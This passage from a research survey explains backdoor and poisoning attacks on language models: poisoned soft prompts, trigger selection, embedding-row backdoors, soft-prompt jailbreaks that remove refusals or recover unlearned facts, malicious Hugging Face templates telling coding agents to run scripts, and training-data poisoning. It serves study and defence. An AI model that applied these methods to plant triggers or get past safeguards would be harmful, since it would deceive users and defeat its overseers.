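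$$\text{score without the trigger} = s + v, \qquad \text{score with the trigger} = s + v + c.$$

Training can change only $v$, and changing $v$ moves both scores by the same amount. But in a transformer, attention makes the prompt's effect depend on the other tokens. For example, training could give a prompt vector a key that matches the trigger's query much better than it matches the queries of ordinary words. Attention would then add a lot of the prompt vector's value to the trigger's representation and very little to those of ordinary words.

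### PPT: a trigger word and a target label

Du, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *PPT*, poisoned soft prompts for the smaller "base" versions of BERT, RoBERTa and T5, which they kept frozen. Each prompt had 20 vectors, placed before a template that turned classification into filling in a blank, as in "I would highly recommend this. It was ___." A fixed list then converted the model's word into a class, such as "great" into "positive".

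Each triggered example was a text from another class with the rare string "cf" added at the start and its label changed to the target. These examples equalled 10% of the clean data. The attack term in the published objective is the share of triggered texts that the model does not assign to the target class. Most small changes to the prompt leave this share unchanged, so it gives gradient descent no useful gradient. In practice, training with an ordinary loss on the combined clean and triggered data amounts to pursuing the same objective.

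The attack succeeded on 99.19% to 100% of triggered inputs for every model and task. The table shows its effect on clean accuracy, with the percentage for an unpoisoned soft prompt first and the poisoned one second.

| Task | BERT | RoBERTa | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film review sentences) | 90.71 → 90.48 | 93.11 → 92.08 | 93.57 → 93.57 |
| IMDb (full film reviews) | 91.26 → 91.40 | 93.90 → 94.01 | 93.82 → 93.52 |
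| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 83.60 → 84.76 | 83.95 → 84.42 | 79.77 → 79.77 |
| Twitter (toxic posts) | 94.31 → 94.35 | 94.29 → 94.29 | 94.04 → 94.22 |
| Enron (spam) | 98.70 → 98.68 | 98.70 → 98.65 | 98.32 → 99.07 |
| Lingspam (spam) | 99.83 → 99.83 | 99.83 → 100.00 | 99.83 → 99.48 |
| QNLI (question and sentence) | 83.81 → 83.96 | 86.05 → 86.53 | 92.53 → 81.36 |
| RTE (does one sentence imply another?) | 54.51 → 54.15 | 62.81 → 65.34 | 76.53 → 70.76 |

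In 22 of the 24 cases, poisoning lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point, and sometimes raised it. The other two cases were T5 on the two tasks that compare sentences, where accuracy fell by 11 points on QNLI and nearly 6 on RTE. The RTE drop amounts to only about 16 answers, since the test set has 277 examples, but the QNLI drop amounts to about 610. Du and colleagues guess that T5's design makes it more fragile on these tasks. A user who compared T5's poisoned QNLI prompt with a clean one would probably choose the clean one.

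An attacker needs fairly few triggered examples, but more than a handful. On SST-2, which has about 60,000 training sentences, 300 triggered examples were enough for a good success rate. With about 180, the attack worked on 99.2% of inputs for T5 and 86.4% for BERT, but only 21.3% for RoBERTa. With about 60, it failed on all three. Longer prompts helped when there were about 120 triggered examples, where going from 20 vectors to 50 raised RoBERTa's success rate from 11.4% to 81.5%. When the default 10% of training examples were triggered, a prompt of one vector reached 99%.

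Du and colleagues also trained five backdoors into one prompt, one for each class of a five-class review task. Each trigger worked more than 99% of the time on average. They report no damage to normal accuracy, but in their results T5's accuracy falls from 55.11% to 41.99%. The 2021 embedding-row attack put five triggers into one classifier with no loss of accuracy. Its triggers used separate rows of the embedding table, so they didn't interfere with each other, whereas the backdoors in a soft prompt and the task itself all have to share the same vectors.

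An attacker may not have the data that users will apply the prompt to, and whether the backdoor works on that data depends a lot on the model and the task. When Du and colleagues trained prompts on SST-2 and used them on spam and toxicity tasks, the trigger "cf" still produced the target word in 83% to 100% of cases, but clean accuracy was between 18% and 70%, too low for anyone to keep using the prompt. Moving from SST-2 to IMDb is more realistic because both are about films, and the success rate there was 97.6% for T5, 73.1% for BERT and 31.1% for RoBERTa. A prompt trained on toxic tweets did better on OffensEval, with at least 99.8% success and 80% to 83% clean accuracy.

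### BadPrompt: choosing triggers when examples are scarce

People often use prompt tuning because they have very little labelled data. *BadPrompt* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studied tasks with 16 training examples per class. The attacker is a service provider that takes a customer's small training set and returns a trained prompt model with a backdoor.

With so little data, every example the attacker alters is a noticeable share of the whole. Cai and colleagues found that older attacks either needed more poisoned examples or ruined clean accuracy. Their answer was to pick triggers that need little teaching:

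1. They train a clean model and take the training texts that already belong to the target class. From these they draw random combinations of words and keep the 20 or so that the clean model most strongly associates with that class.
2. They discard combinations that the model represents in much the same way as texts from other classes, since those could cause mistakes on ordinary inputs. The measure is the cosine similarity between the model's internal vector for the candidate, $h^\tau_i$, and the average vector for the other classes:

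$$\gamma_i = \cos\!\left( h^\tau_i,\; \frac{1}{|D_{nt}|} \sum_{x \in D_{nt}} h_x \right)$$

3. A small trained scoring function then chooses the best remaining trigger for each text, so different inputs can get different triggers.

The attack was tested on RoBERTa-large with two prompt-training methods, P-tuning and DART, and five classification datasets. Attack success ranged from 89.4% to 99.2% and clean accuracy from 85.0% to 92.2%. On three of the datasets, two poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 97% with DART.

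Some of this success may come from the trigger words themselves rather than a backdoor. The method looks for words that already point to the target class, so adding them to a review could fool a clean model too. Du and colleagues checked for this by adding their trigger to inputs for an unpoisoned prompt. The comparison in *BadPrompt* starts at two poisoned examples rather than zero, so it doesn't separate the effect of the words from the effect of the poisoning.

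One of the older attacks in that comparison, the 2021 embedding-row attack, had a very high success rate but only about 50% clean accuracy on two-class tasks. The low accuracy is surprising because replacing a rare token's row can't affect texts that don't contain the token. The version Cai and colleagues adapted for prompt models probably changed more than that row.

BadPrompt also doesn't keep the language model frozen. Its objective has the same two sums as PPT's, but $\theta$ includes the parameters of both the prompt and the language model. The customer therefore has to accept the whole altered model, since loading only the prompt into a clean copy of RoBERTa would leave out part of the backdoor. This is easy to miss because the title, *Backdoor Attacks on Continuous Prompts*, mentions only prompts.

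### TrojFSP: the same problem with a frozen model

In *TrojFSP*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2023) kept the 16 examples per class but froze the language model. They first tried the obvious method of adding triggered examples and training all 20 prompt vectors on the mixture. On SST-2 with RoBERTa-Large, the backdoor worked on 94.1% of triggered inputs, but clean accuracy fell from 78.1% to 56.5%, not far above guessing. They identified three causes and addressed each one.

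Relabelling makes the classes unequal. With $n$ classes of $m$ examples, an attacker who copies a fraction $\alpha$ of each other class, adds the trigger and relabels the copies gives the target class

$$m + m\alpha(n-1)$$

examples in total. For two classes of 16 and $\alpha = 0.5$, that means 24 examples against 16, and the prompt learns to favour the target class everywhere. This hardly matters with thousands of examples and a small $\alpha$, but with 16 a small $\alpha$ leaves almost nothing to learn the backdoor from. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the attack succeeded only 35% of the time. Zheng and colleagues instead multiply the loss on the target class's clean examples by a factor $\beta$, chosen so that

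$$\beta + \alpha(n-1) = 1.$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$, the 16 clean target examples count as 8, and adding the 8 triggered examples brings the total back to 16.

The prompt also overfits. Twenty vectors contain thousands of adjustable numbers, enough to memorise 32 examples without learning anything general. The loss on test data was 50% to 85% higher than on training data. To limit overfitting, Zheng and colleagues poison only one of the 20 vectors and leave the others as they were in a clean prompt. They choose the vector that matters least to the normal task by measuring how much the clean loss changes when they scale each vector up or down.

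The last cause is attention. In the naive attack, the model paid about as much attention to the poisoned prompt with the trigger as without it, so the prompt disturbed ordinary inputs and had too little effect on triggered ones. Zheng and colleagues added a term to the loss that addresses this directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}} = \sum_{x \in D_c} \sum_{h,l} \big\lVert \text{attn}_{h,l}(x, p) \big\rVert_\infty \;-\; \sum_{x^* \in D_p} \sum_{h,l} \big\lVert \text{attn}_{h,l}(x^*, p) \big\rVert_\infty$$

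Here $p$ is the poisoned vector, and $\text{attn}_{h,l}$ is the attention between $p$ and the text in head $h$ of layer $l$. The $\infty$ norm is the largest value. Minimising the loss lowers attention to $p$ for clean text and raises it for text that contains the trigger.

The table shows what each step adds on SST-2 with RoBERTa-Large.

| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) |
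|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 78.1 | – |
| Naive poisoning | 56.5 | 94.1 |
| Balanced classes | 68.3 | 81.4 |
| Balanced classes, one poisoned vector | 75.1 | 93.5 |
| Balanced classes, one poisoned vector, attention loss | 77.5 | 99.3 |

Balancing the classes alone recovered much of the accuracy but weakened the backdoor. Restricting the poison to one vector improved both accuracy and the backdoor. When Zheng and colleagues poisoned all 20 vectors with the other two techniques in place, clean accuracy fell to 64.2%, so giving the backdoor more vectors does not always help the attacker. PPT benefited from longer prompts, but it had thousands of clean examples to constrain them.

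The trigger is a sentence structure instead of a word. A paraphrasing model rewrites the input to fit a chosen grammatical template, which activates the backdoor. The text contains no odd string, but the attacker has to be able to rewrite whole sentences, and a user might occasionally activate the backdoor by accident by writing a sentence with that structure.

Zheng and colleagues tested the attack on five datasets with RoBERTa-Large, T5-Base and GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that generates text from left to right. Success rates averaged over five runs ranged from 97.3% to 99.9%, with the low end slightly below the "over 99%" in the abstract. Poisoning reduced clean accuracy by at most 1.7 points on the two smaller models and 3.1 on GPT-J. The GPT-J results matter because a prompt vector at the start of that model's input can't attend to the tokens after it, so the backdoor must work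 through later tokens attending to the prompt. In BERT, the prompt can also attend to the trigger.

They also ran the earlier attacks on a frozen RoBERTa-Large with 16 examples per class of SST-2. PPT reached 90.1% attack success with 70.5% clean accuracy, and BadPrompt reached 86.1% success with 68.0% clean accuracy. BadPrompt's own paper reports at least 97.1% success and 92.0% clean accuracy on the same dataset, which suggests that BadPrompt depends heavily on changing the language model. Freezing the model explains part of the accuracy gap, because even the clean prompt scored only 78.1%.

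### PoisonPrompt: training the trigger as well

Yao, Lou and Qin (2023), in *PoisonPrompt*, posted their attack two months before *TrojFSP*, for attackers who have plenty of data. They reserve 5% of the training set for triggered examples and keep the language model frozen. Unlike Du and colleagues, they don't fix the trigger in advance. They look for the trigger $\tau$ that works best with the prompt trained alongside it:

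$$\tau^* = \arg\min_{\tau} \mathcal{L}_b\big(P^*(\tau), \tau\big) \quad \text{where} \quad P^*(\tau) = \arg\min_{P} \mathcal{L}_p(P, \tau)$$

Training alternates between two nested problems. The inner one trains the prompt on clean and triggered examples, and the outer one searches for trigger tokens that make the attacker's output likely. Gradient descent adjusts the prompt's numbers, but the trigger has to consist of real tokens, so the training program uses gradients to shortlist candidates and then tests which one gives the highest attack success rate.

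Yao and colleagues tested prompt backdoors on BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA-7B with six datasets. They poisoned soft prompts of 10 to 32 vectors and hard prompts of four real tokens. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in every test, and usually more often with soft prompts. For LLaMA-7B on MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the paper's text gives a success rate of 93.2% for the hard prompt and 100% for both kinds of soft prompt. So a backdoor can also work with real tokens, although vectors that match no real word help.

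The accuracy loss was under 10% compared with clean prompts, and smaller for soft prompts than for hard ones. A loss near 10% would be easy to notice, though Yao and colleagues call the drop modest. The success rates are hard to compare with PPT's because PoisonPrompt has an easier goal. It picks its target words from those the model already predicts as likely for the blank, while a PPT attacker needs a particular wrong class.

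### Soft prompts computed from a knowledge graph

A soft prompt can be computed for each question instead of being a fixed list of vectors. Some question-answering systems do this with a knowledge graph, a database of entities and the relations between them. They look up the part of the graph related to the question, and a small neural network turns it into a vector that goes in front of the text. The language model also receives the same facts as text.

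In *BadSKP*, Lyu, Han and colleagues (2026) found that this vector can protect the system. They hid a request for someone's personal information in the graph's entry for Cornell University, then asked about the university's newspapers. Systems that used only text refused to answer. Systems that also used the vector named the newspapers correctly, but one of them refused when the researchers replaced the vector with zeros or random numbers. The vector seems to keep the model focused on the question, although this test covered only ten questions about one university.

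An attacker who controls the vector can use the same influence. Lyu and colleagues considered an attacker who releases a poisoned version of the network that computes it, with the language model frozen. The training objective again includes a loss on clean questions, because the network processes every question:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \left[\, 0.4\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{backdoor}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} \,\right]$$

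Here $\theta$ denotes the network's parameters. The alignment loss pushes the gradients of the other two losses to point the same way, so that a user who later fine-tunes the network on clean data also reinforces the backdoor.

Lyu and colleagues also tested an attacker who edits only the graph, adding up to 15 false entries linked to the trigger entity. This attack needs no clean loss because the system retrieves the false entries only for questions about that entity, so other questions should be unaffected. Embedding-row attacks need no clean loss for much the same reason.

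In the main experiments with Llama 2, the poisoned network made a system called G-Retriever refuse 87% to 100% of questions about the trigger entity. Editing only the graph caused refusals 93% to 100% of the time, while attacks through the text alone caused them at most 3% of the time. Neither version of Lyu and colleagues' own attack lowered G-Retriever's clean accuracy by more than five points, from a starting point of only 55% to 73%. The attacker needs to know how the whole system works, which Lyu and colleagues describe as a worst case.

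### Do people share soft prompts?

All these attacks depend on somebody using a prompt, or a network that produces prompts, from a source they can't fully trust. The papers describe plausible sources. Du and colleagues mention OpenPrompt, a toolkit from Tsinghua University that can load prompts trained by other people, and imagine an attacker uploading a poisoned prompt to GitHub. Zheng and colleagues assume the same malicious service provider as Cai and colleagues. Lyu and colleagues suggest public repositories such as Hugging Face as a source.

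None of this shows how common the practice is. Yao and colleagues say that prompts are valuable assets people already trade, and cite the online marketplace PromptBase. But PromptBase is a market for written prompts, which isn't evidence of a market for trained vectors, and they give no figures for either.

Sharing of soft prompts is probably limited. A soft prompt generally works only with the model it was trained for, so each new model makes the old prompts obsolete. Services that accept only text can't load one. Newer models also follow written instructions well, so there is much less need for a trained prompt in simple tasks such as sorting reviews.

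Recent security research also covers LoRA adapters, another kind of small shared file, which contain additions to a model's weight matrices. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes both PoisonPrompt and two attacks that spread through poisoned LoRA files. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) proposes a defence for people who download adapters from third parties, and tests it against five backdoor attacks. In one of them, the word "BadMagic" makes the model comply with requests it should refuse. Like a soft prompt, an adapter leaves the original model file unchanged, so a user who checks only that file would miss a backdoor in either one.

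Apart from those in *BadSKP*, the experiments on poisoned soft prompts used models from 2023 or earlier and tasks with a short list of possible answers. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that results might differ for text generation. The most plausible targets today are probably specialised systems that compute soft prompts internally, like those Lyu and colleagues attacked, because users may install the component that does this without thinking of it as a prompt.

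## What must the attacker have access to?

An adversarial embedding takes little compute to train. But to harm other people, the attacker also needs them to use the altered model or prompt, and the trigger has to appear in the model's input.

### Five requirements

Embedding-row attacks and poisoned soft prompts have the same basic requirements:

1. The attacker needs the model's parameters. Backpropagation finds the gradient for an input vector by working back through every layer, which is impossible without the numbers in those layers. Another model's parameters are rarely good enough, because most trained vectors fail when moved to a different model.
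2. The attacker needs attack data, which defines the output that training aims for. Ten pairs were enough for most SOS attacks. The maker of a poisoned soft prompt needs clean data as well.
3. The attacker needs a graphics processor with enough memory to run the model and backpropagate through it.
4. Someone has to load the altered file or prompt. Until then, the vector affects nobody.
5. The trigger has to reach the model's input, because the backdoor does nothing without it.

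The attack needs much less memory than full fine-tuning because it changes so few numbers. Fully fine-tuning a 14 GB model with Adam also requires storing a gradient and two running averages for every parameter, which brings the total to 56 GB at the same precision. An attacker who trains one vector stores those extra values for only 4,096 numbers. Both methods need further memory for the model's intermediate results, but this saving helps explain how Yang and colleagues could use a single 40 GB processor.

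The paper describes an open model as its attack's "sole assumption". That is roughly all the attacker needs for training, but the attacker must also publish the altered model on a site such as Hugging Face or GitHub, and someone must then choose to use it.

An outsider can't meet the first and fourth requirements for a closed model, one that a company offers only through a text interface. The outsider can collect attack data, rent a processor and type any trigger, but can't compute gradients through the company's model or replace a row in its embedding table. The interface doesn't accept a soft prompt either. An employee who can edit the model file, or a thief who has copied the parameters and can also alter the company's version, wouldn't face these obstacles.

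A text interface also gives no protection if the company built its product on a poisoned open model. Users can't see which copy of the model the company downloaded, and the trigger works when entered as ordinary text.

Fendley and colleagues distinguish data poisoning, in which the victim trains a model on the attacker's data, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the training and hands over the trained model. Soft prompt attacks are a form of model poisoning. A closed model can still be vulnerable to data poisoning if its developer trains it on text that outsiders can supply.

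The access an attacker needs depends on whether they republish a model, supply a soft prompt, or attack a model on their own computer.

| | Republished model | Supplied soft prompt | Attacker's own copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model parameters | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Training data | Attack pairs | Attack pairs and clean data | As little as one request |
| What the attacker alters | A row of the embedding table | The prompt file | No stored file |
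| Must someone else load it? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Must a trigger reach the input? | Yes | Yes | No, the attacker inserts the vector directly |

### Republishing an open model

People have practical reasons to download a model from someone other than its developer. Meta made users request access to Llama 2 and wait for approval, while unofficial copies were available immediately. Quantised copies also run on cheaper hardware. In March 2024, the official 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model had 1,412,357 downloads on Hugging Face, and a quantised version from a single user had 248,317. Yang and colleagues cite these figures to show how many people an altered copy could reach, not because they suspected that version of containing a backdoor.

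Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model, since one person or automated system can download a file repeatedly. Attackers can also inflate them. On 7 May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found malware in a Hugging Face repository that imitated Privacy Filter, an OpenAI model for removing personal information from text. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) reports that the repository copied OpenAI's description almost exactly and included a program that fetched password-stealing software for Windows. The repository was among the site's top trending ones, with over 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considered these figures "almost certainly artificially inflated", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*. Hugging Face disabled access to the repository,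 The Hacker News (2026) reports.

*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face in November 2026 and identified five as malicious. All five were GGUF files, a format for running models on personal computers, and people had downloaded them a combined 2,428 times. The attackers had changed the chat template, a small script that software applies to each prompt before the model reads it.

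Two of the models had a Windows program hidden after the end of their parameters. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) explains that their altered templates made them begin every reply with a command to unpack and run the program. The templates of the other three contained a hidden instruction for AI coding agents to download and run a script whenever the user typed "What is". This is close to a backdoor triggered by an everyday phrase, although the instruction was in the template and not in an embedding.

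Another attacker that month uploaded a supposedly tuned version of Llama 3.2 that contained a password stealer instead of a model. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) attributes the upload to an AI agent. Hugging Face disabled the attacker's repositories the same day, and the security company JFrog found no sign of real victims.

These cases show that attackers use model-sharing sites and that some people download what they upload. None of the cases involved an adversarial embedding, and there appears to be no public report of one in a real attack. That is weak evidence that nobody has tried it, because a search for hidden programs and altered templates would miss a changed embedding row. Criminals may also have little reason to use embeddings, since a backdoor in an embedding can change only what the model writes, while a program that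 steals passwords benefits them as soon as it runs.

### Supplying a soft prompt

An attacker who supplies a poisoned soft prompt must match it to the exact model the victim already uses, but doesn't have to persuade the victim to switch models. The attack is easier for a provider who trains prompts to order than for a stranger who posts one online, because the customer names the model and sends examples of the task. Finding a victim is probably the hardest part, since few people seem to exchange soft prompts.

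### Attacking one's own copy

A person who runs an open model can put trained vectors straight into its input. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, tested this on four 7-billion-parameter models: Llama 2, Vicuna, Mistral and LlamaGuard, which Meta built to screen text for harmful content. As in SOS, they added vectors after a harmful request and trained them to make the model begin its answer by agreeing. The update uses only the sign of each gradient:

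$$e_{\text{adv}} \leftarrow e_{\text{adv}} - \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla \mathcal{L})$$

Every number in the vector therefore moves up or down by the same amount, $\alpha$, whatever the size of its gradient. Schwinn and colleagues compared this rule with four alternatives, including Adam, and found it the most stable.

The researchers trained some vectors for a single request and others to work on many. On Llama 2, the single-request attacks succeeded 68.5% of the time if only the first agreeing answer counted, and 100% if any answer during training could count. The second figure is relevant to someone working on their own computer, who can try as often as they like and keep the best answer. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained no standard refusal phrase, and the researchers did not check whether the answers were correct.

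They also compared the vectors with fine-tuning, the other main way to remove a model's refusals. They trained one shared attack on 130 harmful requests and tested it on the remaining three-quarters of the collection. Fine-tuning Llama 2 for 50 steps on conversations designed to provoke harmful answers gave a success rate of 88.8%. The vectors matched that after 30 steps, using less memory, and reached 93.6% after 90. The higher figure doesn't show that the vectors are more effective, because the fine-tuning stopped at 50 steps.

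### Recovering what a model was meant to forget

Schwinn and colleagues used the same method to test unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model lose particular information. One model they tested was a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Of 55 questions about the books, the original Llama 2 answered 19 correctly (34.5%) and the unlearned version answered 2 correctly (3.6%).

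The researchers trained vectors to make the unlearned model start its answer confidently, using target sentences that didn't reveal the answer. The most successful version used one vector for all the questions and also read candidate words from the model's middle layers, in case they held an answer that the last layer suppressed. This raised the score to 30.9%, or 17 questions. Using the last layer alone gave 25.5%.

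The attack got many attempts at each question, and one correct attempt was enough. The original model's 34.5% came from a single attempt, so it isn't directly comparable with the attack's score. Repeated attempts explain much of the recovery, because sampling 100 random answers per question without any trained vector already gave 27.8%, compared with 38.2% when sampling was combined with trained vectors. Unlearning had left a lot of the information in the model, but the trained vectors added fairly little to the recovery.

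The second test has a cleaner baseline because it uses TOFU, a set of invented facts that a model can't have learned from ordinary text. Schwinn and colleagues taught the facts to Llama 2, then used two unlearning methods to remove 1% of them. They measured how much the words in the model's answers overlapped with those in the correct answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. With ordinary questions, the overlap was 0.28 for one method and 0.26 for the other, and it rose to between 0.49 and 0.54 with trained vectors.

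The training target for every TOFU question was "Sure, the answer is", so training didn't put the facts into the vectors. Vectors trained on a quarter of the questions also worked on the rest, with an overlap of up to 0.52, so the information must have come from the model's parameters.

The vectors in these experiments existed only in the input while the model was running, and the attacker chose when to use them. None of the experiments overwrote a row of the embedding table, so there was no implanted trigger and no altered file for anyone else to download. If the attacker saved the vector in the table and shared the model, it would become an embedding-row attack. Yang and colleagues consider a provider who does this openly, giving other attackers a model with a built-in jailbreak token. Those attackers would know about the token, and the people at risk would be those they targeted using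 the model's answers.

### Servers that accept vectors

Some servers let clients send vectors instead of text, so an attacker can use a trained vector on a model that someone else runs. According to *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, from the documentation for vLLM, widely used open software for running language models, an operator can switch this on with `--enable-prompt-embeds`. Clients can then put vectors anywhere in a chat message, before or after text. NVIDIA's server product has the same feature, which NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* presents as a privacy measure because the server doesn't receive the user's original text.

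If the server runs an open model, an attacker can train a vector on a private copy and send it to the server, without having to get anyone to use an altered file. The vector affects only the requests that contain it, so it doesn't leave a backdoor for other users. This is the same kind of attack that Schwinn and colleagues carried out, but on somebody else's computer.

An attacker who already has the model gains little from running it remotely unless the server has something extra, such as a confidential system prompt or access to private documents. An application that adds its own system prompt to the client's vectors could be open to prompt stealing. Text filters could not check these vectors, which skip both the tokenizer and the embedding table. A closed model whose interface accepted vectors would still be harder to attack, because without gradients the attacker would have to search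 by trial and error.

Client-supplied vectors also change where an embedding-row attack could take place, because the client or intermediary that converts the text uses its own copy of the embedding table. A poisoned copy would activate the backdoor even if the server's model were clean, and a clean copy would bypass a poisoned table on the server. Both effects follow from how the feature works, but no published work appears to have tested either.

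vLLM's developers tell operators to enable the feature only for trusted users, but the reason they give is that vectors of the wrong shape can crash the server. The security advisories are also about malformed data, not trained vectors. NVD's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw that could crash the server and might let an attacker run code on it. vLLM released a fix in version 0.11.1, but NVD (2026) explains that this only turned the feature off by default, and servers that enabled it remained vulnerable until version 0.13.0. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-73557* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, covers a later flaw that let simultaneous requests get past the check, which vLLM fixed in 0.26.0.

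An attacker who can run code on a server could edit the model file and implant a lasting backdoor. A more direct risk, described in vLLM's *Security* guide, is that the server's API key doesn't protect some functions, including one that can update the model's weights. Someone who can reach the server might therefore be able to alter its model without publishing a modified copy. To prevent this, the guide recommends a separate gateway that blocks everything except the functions users need.

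### Who supplies the trigger?

For jailbreaks and prompt stealing, the attacker normally types the trigger, so they need access to a service that runs the altered model. A rare token is the best trigger because nobody else is likely to type it. The immediate victim is the service's operator, whose instructions leak or whose safeguards fail, and other users may never notice.

An attacker who wants the model to make false claims usually wants ordinary users to type the trigger unknowingly. Those users are the victims, and the attacker never has to contact the service. Fendley and colleagues call this an identity trigger, because the attacker doesn't change the user's input. The everyday phrase "What is" was an identity trigger in the tampered templates of November 2026.

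Yang and colleagues point out that an attacker can reach more people by giving several tokens the same adversarial embedding, so that any of them sets off the backdoor. If the attacker uses several vectors instead, all the trigger tokens have to appear, so ordinary users are unlikely to set off the backdoor by accident.

Their experiments are less informative about triggers that users type unknowingly. They trained each vector at the end of a request, and the trigger also comes at the end in their published backdoor examples, but a user would often type it in the middle of a sentence. The 2021 attack on BERT worked with triggers at random positions, but it had also trained the trigger's embedding row with the trigger at random positions.

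An attacker can also put the trigger in a document or web page that the model will read. The copyright-token experiments did this for a harmless purpose, and the token in the passage changed the model's answer. If the token's vector were malicious, the victim would be anyone who asked the model about the document, even if their question contained nothing unusual. The attacker would need to control some of the text the model reads, but would not need an account with the service.

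## How do these attacks compare with backdoors trained into the weights?

An embedding-row attack needs little computation and doesn't change the model's answers to inputs without its trigger token. But only that token can trigger it, and the attacker has to alter the finished model file. Weight poisoning takes more training and can disturb the model's normal answers, but its trigger can be a topic, a writing style or the length of the input. An attacker who poisons the training data also doesn't need access to the model.

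### Mixing poisoned examples into the training data

The standard method for training a backdoor into a network's weights comes from image recognition. In *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), a customer pays a company to train a network and then checks the result on private test images. The customer specifies the network's design, so a dishonest company can't attach a second network that detects a trigger and overrules the first. The same weights have to classify ordinary images correctly and respond to the trigger. Gu and colleagues achieved this by adding images with a trigger to the training set, giving them the labels the attacker wanted, and training on the mixture.

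Their best-known trigger was a yellow sticky note on a US stop sign, which made the network read the sign as a speed limit. Accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than 1%. They then retrained the network to recognise Swedish signs, as a developer who had downloaded it might do. The trigger still lowered accuracy by 25% on average, although this test didn't measure whether the network gave a wrong answer chosen by the attacker.

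Researchers apply the same method to text, using a rare word instead of the sticky note, and call it BadNet or BadNets. It is the full-retraining baseline in the 2021 embedding-row experiments.

### RIPPLES and the user's fine-tuning

People who download a pretrained model usually fine-tune it, so an attacker who publishes one doesn't control the final weights. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, write the attacker's problem as

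$$\theta_P = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_P\big(\mathrm{FT}(\theta)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_P$ is the loss on triggered inputs and $\mathrm{FT}(\theta)$ is the model after the victim fine-tunes it. Solving this exactly would mean repeating the victim's fine-tuning for every candidate $\theta$. They instead looked at what one fine-tuning step, with learning rate $\eta$, does to the backdoor:

$$\mathcal{L}_P(\theta - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}_{FT}) - \mathcal{L}_P(\theta) \approx -\eta\, \nabla \mathcal{L}_P^\top \nabla \mathcal{L}_{FT}$$

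Suppose the gradient of the attack loss is $(2, 1)$ and the gradient of the victim's loss is $(-1, 1)$. Their inner product is $-1$, so a step with $\eta = 0.1$ raises the attack loss by about 0.1 and weakens the backdoor. Kurita and colleagues penalise such conflicts while planting the backdoor:

$$\mathcal{L}_P(\theta) + \lambda \max\big(0,\, -\nabla \mathcal{L}_P^\top \nabla \mathcal{L}_{FT}\big)$$

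They call this method RIPPLe. If the attacker doesn't have the victim's data, a dataset from a similar task supplies the second gradient.

RIPPLES adds a step called embedding surgery. The attacker finds ten words that strongly suggest the target class, such as "great" and "amazing" for positive reviews, and averages their embeddings. The attacker then replaces each trigger word's embedding row with this average and trains the whole model with RIPPLe. RIPPLES therefore overwrote embedding rows a year before the 2021 embedding-row attack, but only as a starting point for weight poisoning.

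The table shows results for BERT after the victim fine-tuned it for three epochs on SST-2. Each cell gives attack success and then clean accuracy, in percent. A model without a backdoor had a clean accuracy of 92.9%.

| Data used to plant the backdoor | BadNet | RIPPLe | RIPPLES |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 100 / 91.5 | 100 / 93.1 | 100 / 92.3 |
| IMDb reviews | 14.5 / 83.1 | 99.8 / 92.7 | 100 / 92.2 |
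| Yelp reviews | 100 / 90.8 | 100 / 92.4 | 100 / 92.3 |
| Amazon reviews | 100 / 91.4 | 100 / 92.2 | 100 / 92.4 |

BadNet's backdoor survived fine-tuning in all four cases except IMDb, so the gradient penalty mattered most there. Embedding surgery made almost no difference on this task, because RIPPLe already succeeded at least 99.8% of the time without it.

*Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) argues that fine-tuning erases backdoors in a model's higher layers, so it plants them in the first layers. This fits how well the embedding-row attack on BERT survives fine-tuning, because the embedding table comes before all the layers.

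### How many poisoned documents does a large model need?

An attacker who can't publish a model can try to get poisoned text into someone else's training data. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of that data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so an attacker would soon have to write an unrealistic amount to reach a fixed percentage.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The researchers trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the training text and repeated every combination with three random seeds, which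 made 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers compared the perplexity (unpredictability) of the model's output with and without the trigger, and considered a rise of 50 a clear success.

With 250 documents, the rise was above 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. Training the largest model on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smaller one did not weaken the backdoor.

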